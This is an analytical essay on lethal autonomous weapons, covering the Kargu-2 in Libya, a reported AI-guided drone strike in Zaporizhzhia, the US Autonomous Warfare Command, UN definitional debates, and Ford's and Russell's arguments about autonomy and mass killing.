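Many writers have treated an episode in Libya in 2020 as the first time an autonomous weapon hunted people. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area and then dive on a target. Turkey supplied it to forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, which was fighting Khalifa Haftar's army.

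A panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo made the claim in a report to the UN Security Council (2021). The panel wrote that during the government's offensive, which began in March 2020, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

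The panel listed the transfer of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation of the embargo. Its account of the fighting is much weaker evidence that a Kargu-2 killed someone without an operator. The word "or" leaves open whether piloted drones or autonomous weapons made any given attack, and "remotely engaged" could describe a weapon under human control. The sentence about connectivity describes what the weapons' programming allowed, which may not be how soldiers used them. The account gives no date, place or victim for an attack by a Kargu-2 acting alone. The panel drew on confidential military sources, UN mission reports, published analysis and social media commentary, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

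If soldiers used the Kargu-2 as the panel described, it either chose targets within limits or searched for them freely, depending on the instructions they gave it. If an operator instead watched through its camera and picked the target, it was a guided weapon. The panel's report also lists a Harpy among the arms that reached the government's side, so an autonomous weapon may have been used in Libya even if the Kargu-2 was always under human control.

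### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Two independent Russian news sites, Meduza (*NYT*, 2026) and The Insider (*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026), relayed the newspaper's findings.

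Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. As it approached, software searched for the kind of object it was trained to recognise, reportedly propane tanks, and picked the final target. The drone therefore chose within fairly narrow limits. Ruberry's (2026) headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is accurate about the last part of the flight but could suggest that no person had chosen the petrol station. Schwarz and Dorsey are more exact in Asia Times, where they write that people set the destination and the AI system chose the precise target. They see the attack as part of a slide towards full autonomy.

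The evidence that no operator was involved is fairly strong. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This is weaker evidence that the software chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Unencrypted code on an onboard computer is better evidence of that. Ukrainian experts said the code showed what kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

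All of this comes from Ukrainian officials, military experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons against civilians. Times reporters saw two wrecked drones themselves and photographed the small commercial computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed were its products. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The attack is much better documented than anything the UN panel described in Libya.

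The case is a less clear example of software choosing whom to kill. According to The Insider, the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to steer around a nearby building. The three people died because of that failure, and there is no sign that the drone mistook them for a target. A human pilot might have avoided the building, but hitting propane tanks at a petrol station could have killed as many people or more.

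A person had also chosen to attack a petrol station in a city. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, though one that supplies an army can be a lawful target. If this attack was unlawful, the fault may lie in that choice, and a pilot with a perfect video link could have made the same unlawful attack. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would not cover this drone, because it looked for tanks. But the ICRC also proposes a limit on attacks where civilians are present, which would have ruled out using the drone there.

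Investigators may not get such good evidence again. They could read the code only because nobody had encrypted it. CSIS found that Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it. If Russia does the same, investigators may find a drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna, and be unable to tell whether it chose its target or followed a fixed route.

### What both armies are testing

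In March 2025, CSIS wrote that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was not good enough, and that people still decided whether to attack. A widely reported Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 had used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely.

That description was out of date by the summer of 2026. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov said Ukraine was running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, using AI systems that select targets independently. By late August, no deaths had been reported from the Ukrainian tests. Such attacks are still rare compared with the rest of the drone war because, as Meduza notes, armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that operators had already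 picked.

One Ukrainian company told CSIS that it wants to build a drone that can fly to a set zone, find targets and attack them without communications. The drone would choose targets only within that zone, but the zone could be a single field or most of a district. The accounts from Libya and Ukraine do not establish that a drone searching freely has killed anyone. According to NPR, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

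Ukraine's position shows how hard restraint is for a country at war. Its officers told CSIS that they wanted to keep people in charge of decisions to attack, but they also wanted as much autonomy as would make their forces more effective. These aims conflict when a drone loses contact with its pilot. They can have it turn back, which wastes the flight, or let it pick a target. Turning back becomes harder to defend in Kyiv once Russia has started to let its drones choose targets, although Schwarz and Dorsey rightly say that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from the law of war.

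### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces around the lessons of this war. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. The command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each service will also set up its own command beneath it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

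The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of a plan to triple spending on autonomous warfare. The figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as cited by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

The command's name implies more autonomy than its mission does. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a memo of 30 November in which the project's two leaders describe the task as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". "Unmanned" covers both drones piloted from the ground and drones that choose their own targets. CSIS found that soldiers in Ukraine similarly use "autonomous" loosely, for almost any unmanned machine. The $74 billion is therefore not a budget for autonomous weapons in the sense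 relevant to the UN talks, and part of it would pay for shooting drones down.

Even so, the plan creates a strong incentive to let software choose targets. Its leaders want to win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap drones, and Hegseth compared the drones to the longbows with which a small English army beat a larger French one at Agincourt. Each longbow needed an archer, and if the Pentagon buys cheap drones in very large numbers, it will face Ukraine's shortage of pilots on a larger scale. The obvious solution is to have one person launch many drones that find their own targets. Once the Pentagon had the drones, the senior officials who must approve most new autonomous weapons would be under pressure to do so.

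The command is not yet fully established. The memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, with a nominee for commander by 7 January and talks with Congress about its powers by the end of December. A new command of this rank needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if the legislation does not pass, so some of the work could go ahead without a vote.

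## Whether autonomy is only a matter of degree

According to Ukrainian investigators, a person chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and software chose what to hit there. Many older weapons also divide the choice of target between a person and a machine. Some opponents of a ban conclude that autonomy is only a matter of degree, with no sharp line between the weapons that campaigners fear and those that armed forces have used for decades.

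### The argument from older weapons

Christopher Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, wrote in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that human control may be more like a continuum than a choice between "human" and "no human". A sea mine can detect the sound of a particular kind of submarine, and an anti-tank mine can detect the clank of a tank's tracks. Some artillery shells scan the ground as they fall and explode when they detect a tank. The Phalanx naval gun, in automatic mode, shoots down missiles faster than a sailor could respond. People set the criteria for all these weapons in advance, but nobody decides on the particular target. Ford argued that armed forces had adopted them without disaster.

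An ordinary anti-tank mine explodes under any heavy vehicle. A designer could add a sensor so that it spares buses, then let it strike a tank passing nearby. Later versions could fly, first over one stretch of road for a minute, then over a valley for an hour, then over a district for a day. Each weapon differs only slightly from the one before. A treaty that drew its line early in this series would ban weapons that many armies already own. A line near the end would leave most of the feared weapons legal, and one in the middle would treat two nearly identical weapons differently. Ford doubted that the category was definable enough to be "ban-able".

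He also thought some uses far along the continuum would be acceptable, such as weapons hunting armoured vehicles in a desert tank battle, or underwater vehicles fighting each other at sea.

Governments have raised the same worry in the UN talks. Sari records that some delegations wanted a narrow definition so that a treaty would not cover weapons they already used lawfully, and that they gave homing missiles as an example in March 2026. He quotes a September 2025 submission in which the United States argued for excluding missiles that lock on to their target after launch, because the person who fires one generally expects it to find the intended target. The United States also noted that the talks had not focused on landmines, for which an existing protocol to the CCW "already provides a sound legal framework".

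These American submissions are hard to reconcile with Ford's doubts, because each draws a line and gives a reason for it. The Pentagon has also had a working definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, and uses it to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials. So the category is clear enough for some legal purposes. But a ban needs more precision than a review, because misclassifying a weapon for review wastes some time, while misclassifying one under a ban means that a state either gives up a useful weapon or breaks a treaty.

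The landmine is also a poor example of a weapon the world has accepted, because most states have banned the anti-personnel kind. These mines act on their own with almost no technology, and states did not have to settle how autonomous they are before banning them.

### Six dimensions of autonomy

Ford's continuum has a single scale, from full human control to none, but at least six things vary separately: the type of target, the size of the area, how long the weapon operates, whether civilians are present, whether anyone can intervene, and how well people can predict what the weapon will do. Several writers on military autonomy have divided the subject along similar lines. In *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, Cook calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless" without further refinement and proposes testing weapons by time, geography and discernment.

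The table gives a rough score to four weapons. "High" means a high level of concern.

| Dimension | Anti-personnel landmine | Phalanx on a ship at sea | Drone locked on a chosen vehicle | Drone hunting people in a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | High: anyone who steps on it | Low: missiles and aircraft | Low: one vehicle that a person picked | High: people |
| Area | Low: one spot | Low: the air around the ship | Low: the last stretch of the flight | High: many streets |
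| Duration | High: years | Low: while the threat lasts | Low: often under a minute | Medium: until the battery runs out |
| Civilians | High: they return after the fighting | Low: usually few | Medium: some may come near the vehicle | High: they are everywhere |
| Ability to intervene | High: none | Medium: the crew can switch it off but has seconds to do so | High: none if jamming cuts the link | High: none if jamming cuts the link |
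| Predictability | Medium: simple mechanism, unknown victim | Low: few kinds of target | Medium: it may lose the vehicle | High: nobody knows whom it will find |

How the weapons rank depends on which row one reads. Ranked by ability to intervene, the drone locked on a chosen vehicle is as worrying as the one hunting people, even though a person chose the vehicle while looking at it. Ranked by duration, the landmine is the worst of the four and a modern drone is much better. Anyone who says two weapons differ "only in degree" therefore has to say in which respect.

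The scores also fit what states have done. The Phalanx scores low on five of the six dimensions, and few people object to it, while the landmine scores high on four and most states have banned it. This suggests that states have cared more about these dimensions than about whether a machine made the final decision, though four weapons scored by hand can't prove it.

A difference of degree can also be very large. Suppose an army sends out drones to find military lorries in a region where two civilian lorries that look similar pass through each square kilometre every hour. If the drones search one square kilometre for half an hour, they will meet one civilian lorry on average. If they search 100 square kilometres for ten hours, they will meet 2,000. Suppose also that both searches use the same software, which mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a military one, and that there are enough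 drones to attack everything it picks out. On average, the short search would lead to one wrong strike in every hundred missions, and the long one to 20 in a single mission.

A defender of Ford's view could accept all this and reply that the danger comes from the size of the area, the length of time and the presence of civilians, not from autonomy. A barrage of unguided shells on a city would also score badly, and the law of war already covers it. This reply has some force, and it explains why several governments think existing law is enough. But an artillery officer knows where the shells are supposed to land, while the user of a weapon that searches for its targets doesn't know where it will strike, so limits on area and time matter more for such weapons than for most others.

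### Legal limits on a gradual scale

Speed is a matter of degree too, and countries set speed limits even though nobody can say at exactly what speed driving through a village becomes dangerous. A limit of 50 km/h is arbitrary in that 49 or 52 would have done as well, but 150 would not, and having no limit would be worse. The 400-gram limit in the St Petersburg Declaration was arbitrary in the same way.

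The comparison works best for area and duration, which people can measure in square kilometres and minutes, and badly for predictability, which has no agreed unit. A single number would also be too crude, because an hour over open sea is very different from an hour over a market town. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) made this point from the campaign's side in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They argued against requiring the same human control for every autonomous weapon, since milder forms might be enough for some defensive systems and for others in very limited surroundings. They were much stricter about weapons that attack targets of opportunity among civilians. So someone can think that control comes in degrees and still want firm limits.

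The two-tier approach sets such limits, and its ban on targeting people does not depend on how autonomous a weapon is. Switching the target from vehicles to people would be a difference in kind for any weapon in the series that began with the anti-tank mine, even if the weapon worked the same way as before.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how a treaty could draw the line. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", and those whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted phrase comes from the CCW's definition of a mine, the weapon that opponents cite to argue that the line is arbitrary.

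Some cases would still be hard. A weapon that searches for motorcycles will nearly always kill a rider, and one that searches for rifles will find people carrying them. The second part of the ICRC's wording would probably cover the weapon that searches for rifles, but whether it covers the other is less clear. Such difficulties are common in applying rules, and lawyers could settle many of them with examples.

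The working paper would also restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, because a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. The draft report that the experts had before them that August contained neither rule. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog, was still arguing for the first rule.

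Regulating use also removes much of the reason for a narrow definition. Stop Killer Robots wants the talks to cover a wide range of systems and to set prohibitions and obligations within that range. The Phalanx could then fall under the definition and remain legal. A navy might still worry that once a treaty covered its guns, later negotiations would add restrictions, and no wording can rule out such additions.

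### A definition that covers nothing

A government can also avoid a ban by setting too high a threshold for what counts as an autonomous weapon. Russell accused Britain of this in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023. British ministers had said since 2013 that they did not intend to develop weapons that operate without human intervention, yet they opposed a treaty banning them. Russell asked why a country would refuse to ban weapons it said it would never use.

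The only explanation Russell could find was the British definition. Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent" and called most of what other countries regard as autonomous weapons merely "automated". As Russell put it, a weapon that followed identifiable rules was automated, and only one with mysterious internal workings was autonomous. No such weapon existed, so a ban using that definition would cover "the empty set". Negotiators could not fix this by adding conditions, because conditions can only make a category smaller.

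British statements in Geneva support his reading. According to Sari, Britain argued in 2018 that systems like the Phalanx can detect a target that fits parameters set by their controller, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. But Britain's position was shifting by the time Russell spoke. A month earlier, it had joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on weapons that "can identify, select, and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. This wording is close to the ordinary definition of autonomous weapons, and many existing weapons fit it.

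In 2016 the British defence secretary, Michael Fallon, said it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". This summarises Ford's objection. But a government that has chosen a definition nothing satisfies is partly responsible for the lack of a usable one.

### The definition of September 2026

Paragraph 25 of the experts' report of 4 September 2026 contains a definition that all the states in the Group accepted, including Britain, the United States and Russia. Diplomats call it a "characterization" because they have not agreed that it would define anything in a treaty. Aurel Sari examined its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and called it a mixed success.

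The draft definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", so an autonomous weapon need not be a single machine. A radar in one place, a computer in another and a missile launcher in a third could together count as one. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari took to mean that the weapon needed them to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been outside that definition, because the battery can fire without it. The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target and the computer that checks it may change from one attack to the next, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance.

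Shortly before the Group adopted the report, the chair told delegates that the words "capable of" govern everything after them in the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon therefore meets the definition if it can do what those later words describe, whatever its makers designed it for and whatever it mainly does. The Group had considered proposals to limit the definition by intended purpose or main function, but did not adopt them. This makes the definition much broader. Sari points out that, read literally, it might turn individual sensors and computers into parts of a weapon because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review their legality as they do for new weapons.

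**"Identifying, selecting, and engaging a target."** Because of the word "and", a system must be able to do all three without a person. The experts had changed their minds about this repeatedly. Their 2019 conclusions used "or", a draft of November 2024 used "and/or" between the first two functions, and a draft of May 2025 dropped "identify" because selecting a target normally includes identifying it. "Identify" returned that December. In a study based on the June 2026 draft, Sari found five meanings of the word in the Group's discussions:

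- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the one target a person had already chosen
- matching it to a target profile
- drawing up that profile before the attack
- judging that the target is lawful

Under the last two meanings, the definition could, like the old British one, cover no deployed weapon, because people draw up the target profiles and no deployed weapon makes legal judgements. A sub-paragraph in the June draft dealt with part of this problem by allowing a system to count as autonomous even if a person had chosen the set of potential targets or their characteristics. The chair's explanation of the final text keeps this rule.

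Russell keeps the word "lethal" so that a ban would spare antimissile defences, but paragraph 25 probably does not spare them all. The chair said that "capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, "in a way that results in loss of life." The Phalanx, an antimissile gun, can fire at crewed aircraft too. It would therefore fall under the paragraph because it could kill a pilot, even if its crew only ever used it against missiles.

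**"Without intervention by a human being operating the system."** Ford imagined a state cheating on a ban by having a weapon send a query about whether to shoot and a second computer program answer it. Paragraph 25 would catch this trick fairly well, because the second program is not a human being and, since it operates together with the weapon, would be part of the same combination.

Like the Pentagon's definition, the second sentence of the sub-paragraph excludes a system when the people who plan or carry out an attack choose a specific target or group of targets. But Sari observes that a homing missile is close to being autonomous if the people who fire it let it strike any target of a certain class within a search area.

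The report does not resolve a tension between its definition, which depends on what a weapon can do, and the exception, which depends on what people chose in a particular attack. If the two are read together, as the chair wanted, the same missile could count as an autonomous weapon in one attack but not in another. That may be acceptable or even sensible for rules about use. It would not work for a ban on making or owning certain weapons, because an inspector in a factory can't know how soldiers will fire the missile.

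States also reserved the right to reconsider. Turkey recorded its understanding that paragraph 25 is descriptive and does not prejudge later agreements. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the report as a whole as "significantly watered down". Even so, the report's adoption weakens Ford's 2020 claim, because states that disagreed about nearly everything else agreed on wording for the category, and that wording covers real weapons such as the Harpy.

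### Approval by a click, and approval that can be switched off

Suppose that software finds a vehicle, aims a missile at it and waits, and an officer clicks "approve" without looking. In the ordinary meaning of the words, the officer has intervened, so this would not be an autonomous attack under paragraph 25. Sari accepts that this concern is valid. If a system must perform all three functions by itself to count as autonomous, an army can avoid the definition by giving a person any one of them, and approving without looking might be enough.

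The chair's explanation of the exception for a specific group of targets offers one argument for closing the loophole. He said it meant a group that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", and an officer who accepts a computer's choice without looking at it has arguably determined nothing. But the chair was explaining how a group differs from a class of targets, and nobody had asked him about careless approval. A government could easily defend the reading that a click is enough.

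Sari would return to the simpler formula of a system that selects and engages targets, but would define "selecting" to include everything from the first detection to the final approval. A click would then be only a small part of a selection made mostly by software. This describes the situation better but does not fully solve the problem, because the missile still could not fly until somebody clicked. Article 36 suggests making the lack of necessary human control part of the definition, which would deal with the click directly but lead to an argument about how much control is necessary.

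The word "capable" may do more to close the loophole than any account of what an operator's click of approval amounts to. In many systems, the approval step is a setting. If the operator can turn it off and the system will then find, choose and strike targets alone, the system is capable of doing so even while the setting is on. An army could not take such a system outside the definition by having an officer approve each strike. A Phalanx, for example, would still have that capability with its automatic mode switched off.

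Makers and governments have reasons to describe a weapon's capabilities differently on different occasions. Russell told the House of Lords committee that in Geneva in May 2023, Turkey's ambassador had complained of slander and insisted that the Kargu drone was never autonomous and that nobody had ever claimed it was. Russell had kept copies of the original advertisements, which described autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition. Advertisements don't prove that a weapon works. But if autonomy were judged by what a weapon can do, Turkey could not show that the Kargu wasn't autonomous by saying that operators always picked the targets.

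Whether a weapon counts as capable of autonomy is harder to decide when making it autonomous takes more than changing a setting. A drone that can only follow a vehicle its pilot has chosen may need only new software to choose targets itself. If "capable" includes anything an update could add, nearly every armed drone with a camera and a computer is an autonomous weapon. But if it covers only the software now installed, a state could pass an inspection and update its drones the next day. Russell proposed a physical "air gap" between a piloted drone's onboard computer and the circuits that release its weapon, so that new software alone could not make the drone autonomous. He also suggested checking that a country had roughly enough control stations for its piloted drones.

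Requiring an air gap would give "capable" a clear meaning, but the drones that Ukraine now depends on would not meet the requirement, because software completes their attacks after jamming cuts off the pilot. A treaty would have to exempt them or allow weapons that a single software update could make autonomous.

The word "capable" also does little to cover software that has no weapon attached. According to its users, Lavender would have produced the same names without the approval step, but it would not itself have attacked anyone. The program, the officers' lists and the aircraft were arguably a "combination" operating together, but pilots still carried out the attacks, and few governments would accept such a broad reading.

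### The division of labour between people and machines

Sari concludes from these disputes that the choice between "and" and "or" matters less than which tasks people perform before they activate a weapon and which they leave to the machine. No real weapon performs every task itself. Even with a Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are worth attacking, fill its library of signals and choose where it flies, so calling its selection of targets automatic ignores their part in it.

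Two attacks with the same drone show why this is useful. In one, an officer has watched a depot all morning, knows that no civilians work there, and sends the drone to hit any fuel tank inside the fence. In the other, the officer sends it to find fuel tanks anywhere in a city. Both attacks are autonomous under paragraph 25, since the drone picks the tank. But the first officer has largely chosen the target, while the second has left the drone to find the tanks without anyone checking what is beside them. This makes a commander's legal duty to verify targets harder to meet in the second case.

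Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, goes further in *It Takes a System*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026). He argues that the debate has focused too narrowly on the final moments of targeting. In his view, an AI-enabled weapon consists of people, machines and an institution's rules and habits, and its results depend on how they all interact. The strike on the school in Minab fits this view well, because an old database, ignored alerts and hurried commanders together produced it. Asking only who or what made the final choice of target would miss most of these causes.

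The division of labour is a better guide than the label to how dangerous an attack is. But it can't replace the label, because a treaty has to define which weapons it covers before it can set rules for their use. A treaty could use both by defining the weapons broadly and then setting specific limits on their use. Paragraph 25 could serve as the broad definition, and the ICRC considers it workable for that purpose.

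### What the objection implies about a person in the loop

Ford gave the example of a fighter pilot, who makes the final decision to fire but knows almost nothing about distant aircraft except what software reports after sorting data from many sensors. He thought practically every pilot would fire in response to some warnings, such as one that an enemy fighter was about to shoot. He wrote that people are comfortable with this partly because those who designed the sensors and programmed the software used their judgement. He concluded that human judgement during a weapon's development and deployment may matter more for obeying the law than control at any given moment.

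If he is right, the final human decision differs little from an automatic one, at least when the person has no other source of information. This helps those who defend autonomous weapons, but it weakens the defence that governments and armed forces most often give for their targeting software, which is that a person always makes the final decision. An army that opposes a ban because autonomy is only a matter of degree can't consistently answer questions about a wrong strike by saying that a person's approval makes all the difference.

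Ford's position is consistent, because he emphasises judgement at an earlier stage. An army that takes this view should be ready to show who tested the software and what error rate they accepted.

The same reasoning is a problem for the campaign. The two-tier approach exempts decision-support software because a person approves each target. If approval is also a matter of degree, that exemption is somewhat arbitrary too. A program whose proposals officers accept in seconds may leave less room for human judgement than a drone searching one empty valley. Limiting how many targets an officer may approve in an hour would extend the campaign's own approach to such software, but the proposed treaty was designed to leave that part of military work alone.

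## Stuart Russell's argument about cheap mass killing

Stuart Russell's main objection to autonomous weapons is that they remove the limit that human approval puts on killing. Even an officer who approves each target in a few seconds can approve only so many in a day. Russell thinks that without this limit, a few people could kill enormous numbers of others, and that even the most powerful states would be safer if nobody had these weapons.

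### From one operator to a million weapons

An autonomous weapon needs nobody to steer it, so the number that one person can launch depends on money, not staff. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell used the computing term "scalable" for a service that can do a thousand times as much work with a thousand times as much hardware. Google, for example, answers billions of searches a day by adding computers rather than people. "When you have scalable death," Russell said, "you have a weapon of mass destruction."

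The weapons could also be cheap. A machine that carries no crew and only has to kill one person can be far smaller than a tank or helicopter. In Zeta Alpha's interview *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, Russell said the idea came partly from toys he had bought his children in China, radio-controlled quadcopters that were an inch across and cost about $2.50 each. He later told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a lethal version might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. He expected such weapons to spread as AK-47 rifles have, around 100 million of which are now outside government hands. In *Issues in Science and Technology* he imagined a million of the weapons in one shipping container, though he called the scenario speculative.

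Software could also choose the victims by description. Russell's examples include all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone of a particular religion. Age and sex are fairly easy to judge from camera images, but religion usually isn't, so a weapon set to target people by religion would make many mistakes, though someone planning a massacre might not mind. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the weapons would leave the city standing and free of radiation, which would make them more useful to anyone who wanted to occupy it. An attacker could also go from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

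Russell concludes that powerful states have the most to lose. A large country can already attack with thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, but autonomous weapons might let a terrorist group kill on a similar scale. Those who overlook this usually assume that only their own side will have the weapons, which Russell calls the "sole ownership fallacy". People who say that autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of harm's way forget that the enemy's autonomous weapons would endanger those soldiers.

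Russell was still making the argument in February 2025, when he told AFP that small autonomous weapons were the most dangerous kind because terrorists could buy them "by the million" (AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025)). He said that about 75 countries had developed or used remotely piloted weapons, and that most of those countries were thinking about how to make the weapons fully autonomous.

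### Why Russell starts from self-interest

Russell thinks the campaign's early emphasis on accidental killings was a mistake because better software will make accidents rarer, and some people already argue that armies have a moral duty to build weapons that cause fewer of them. Better software doesn't weaken the argument about mass killing, because people who intend to kill civilians would welcome a weapon that reliably finds its victims. Russell adds that people who debate accuracy assume armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones.

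But his own evidence to the House of Lords committee suggests that the early warnings did some good. He said most AI researchers were surprised at how slowly armed forces had adopted autonomous weapons, given that designing one is easier than designing a self-driving car. He put this down partly to caution, as American policymakers had told him they worried about breaking the law of war. Since Christof Heyns's UN report of 2013, their main worry had been weapons that failed to tell civilians from combatants. So the campaign's emphasis on accidents may have delayed their adoption by several years, even if it will work less well as the software improves.

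Russell has moral objections too, and he was struck by how seriously senior officers take their responsibility for life and death. But he did not expect appeals to morality and honour to persuade the governments that matter, because each distrusts the morality and honour of the others. So when he spoke to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, he tried to show that the weapons would be bad for their own countries.

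Russell says the talk made him extremely popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British. He suspects the Americans and the British thought they had to stay ahead of enemies who would build the weapons anyway. Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela did not lead the world in military AI, so they would have given up little under a ban. The argument appealed much more to the self-interest of governments that expected to face these weapons than to that of governments that expected to have the best ones.

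### Whether 80% is good enough

Russell also argues that autonomous weapons don't have to be very reliable. A self-driving car can't be allowed to make mistakes, but he says a weapon that works 80% of the time is perfectly adequate by military standards, and an attacker who worries about failure can send three.

If each weapon fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time.

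Failures in war often share a cause. Three identical drones run the same software, so if it can't recognise a target in fog, all three will miss. If they rely on satellite navigation, one jammer can send them all astray. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that when drones share information, one drone's error can spread to 10,000.

The table shows how much this matters by varying how often something stops all the weapons at once, while keeping a single weapon's overall chance of success at 80%.

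| How often something stops every weapon | Success with three weapons | Success with ten weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 5% of attacks | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| 10% of attacks | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 20% of attacks | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If all the failures have a shared cause, as in the last row, sending extra weapons at a target does not raise the chance of hitting it. This is a serious problem for an army that must destroy one particular radar, but less of one for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. If 100 weapons go after 100 different people, they will hit 80 on average whether or not the failures are independent. Shared failures only make the result more variable. In the last row, one attack in five would hit nobody and the others would hit everyone, a risk that a terrorist group might well accept.

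The 80% success rate is also optimistic for a defended target, because it is the top of the range CSIS gives for software-guided drones in Ukraine, and that range is probably inflated. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that for some types of drone, three-quarters never reach their targets. At a 25% success rate, an attacker would need 17 weapons instead of three for a 99.2% chance of at least one hit, even if every failure were independent.

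If a weapon fails by killing the wrong person, sending three makes matters worse. Hitting the right target 80% of the time is good enough for a group that wants to massacre civilians, but not for an army that intends to obey the law of war. Russell's standard therefore suits the users he fears better than the governments he was trying to persuade.

### The exchange with Paul Scharre

Paul Scharre published the best-known criticism of the argument a month after the premiere of *Slaughterbots*, the film Russell made to illustrate it. Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, had led the working group behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

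Scharre accepted that people could build such drones. He objected to four other assumptions in the film, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them would work, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018).

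Russell and his colleagues argued that lethal autonomous weapons could be mass-produced. They pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone that was designed to attack people and was already in mass production, and to a test in which three US fighter jets released 103 tiny drones that flew as a group. Neither example quite proved this, because the Switchblade needed an operator and the drones from the jets were unarmed.

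Russell and his colleagues have turned out to be right about quantity. Ukraine alone makes millions of short-range drones a year, and Choussat attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drone strikes. But people still pilot most of these drones for most of the flight, and armies buy them to hit soldiers and vehicles. The palm-sized killer drone in the film has not gone into mass production. Russell's argument doesn't depend on that design, since a weapon built for one purpose can be used for another, but price matters a good deal to it. Choussat estimates that an ordinary attack drone costs about $500 and that the module that lets it finish an attack by itself adds about $500. The total is over a hundred times Russell's figure of £6. A million such drones would cost about $1 billion, half the 2015 budget that Russell and his colleagues estimated for the terrorist group ISIS.

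Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless against small drones a "farce". The United States was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare them, and he thought that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell and his colleagues replied that the British had every reason to develop good defences against German bombing in 1940 and 1941, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties these were at most 1.5% effective.

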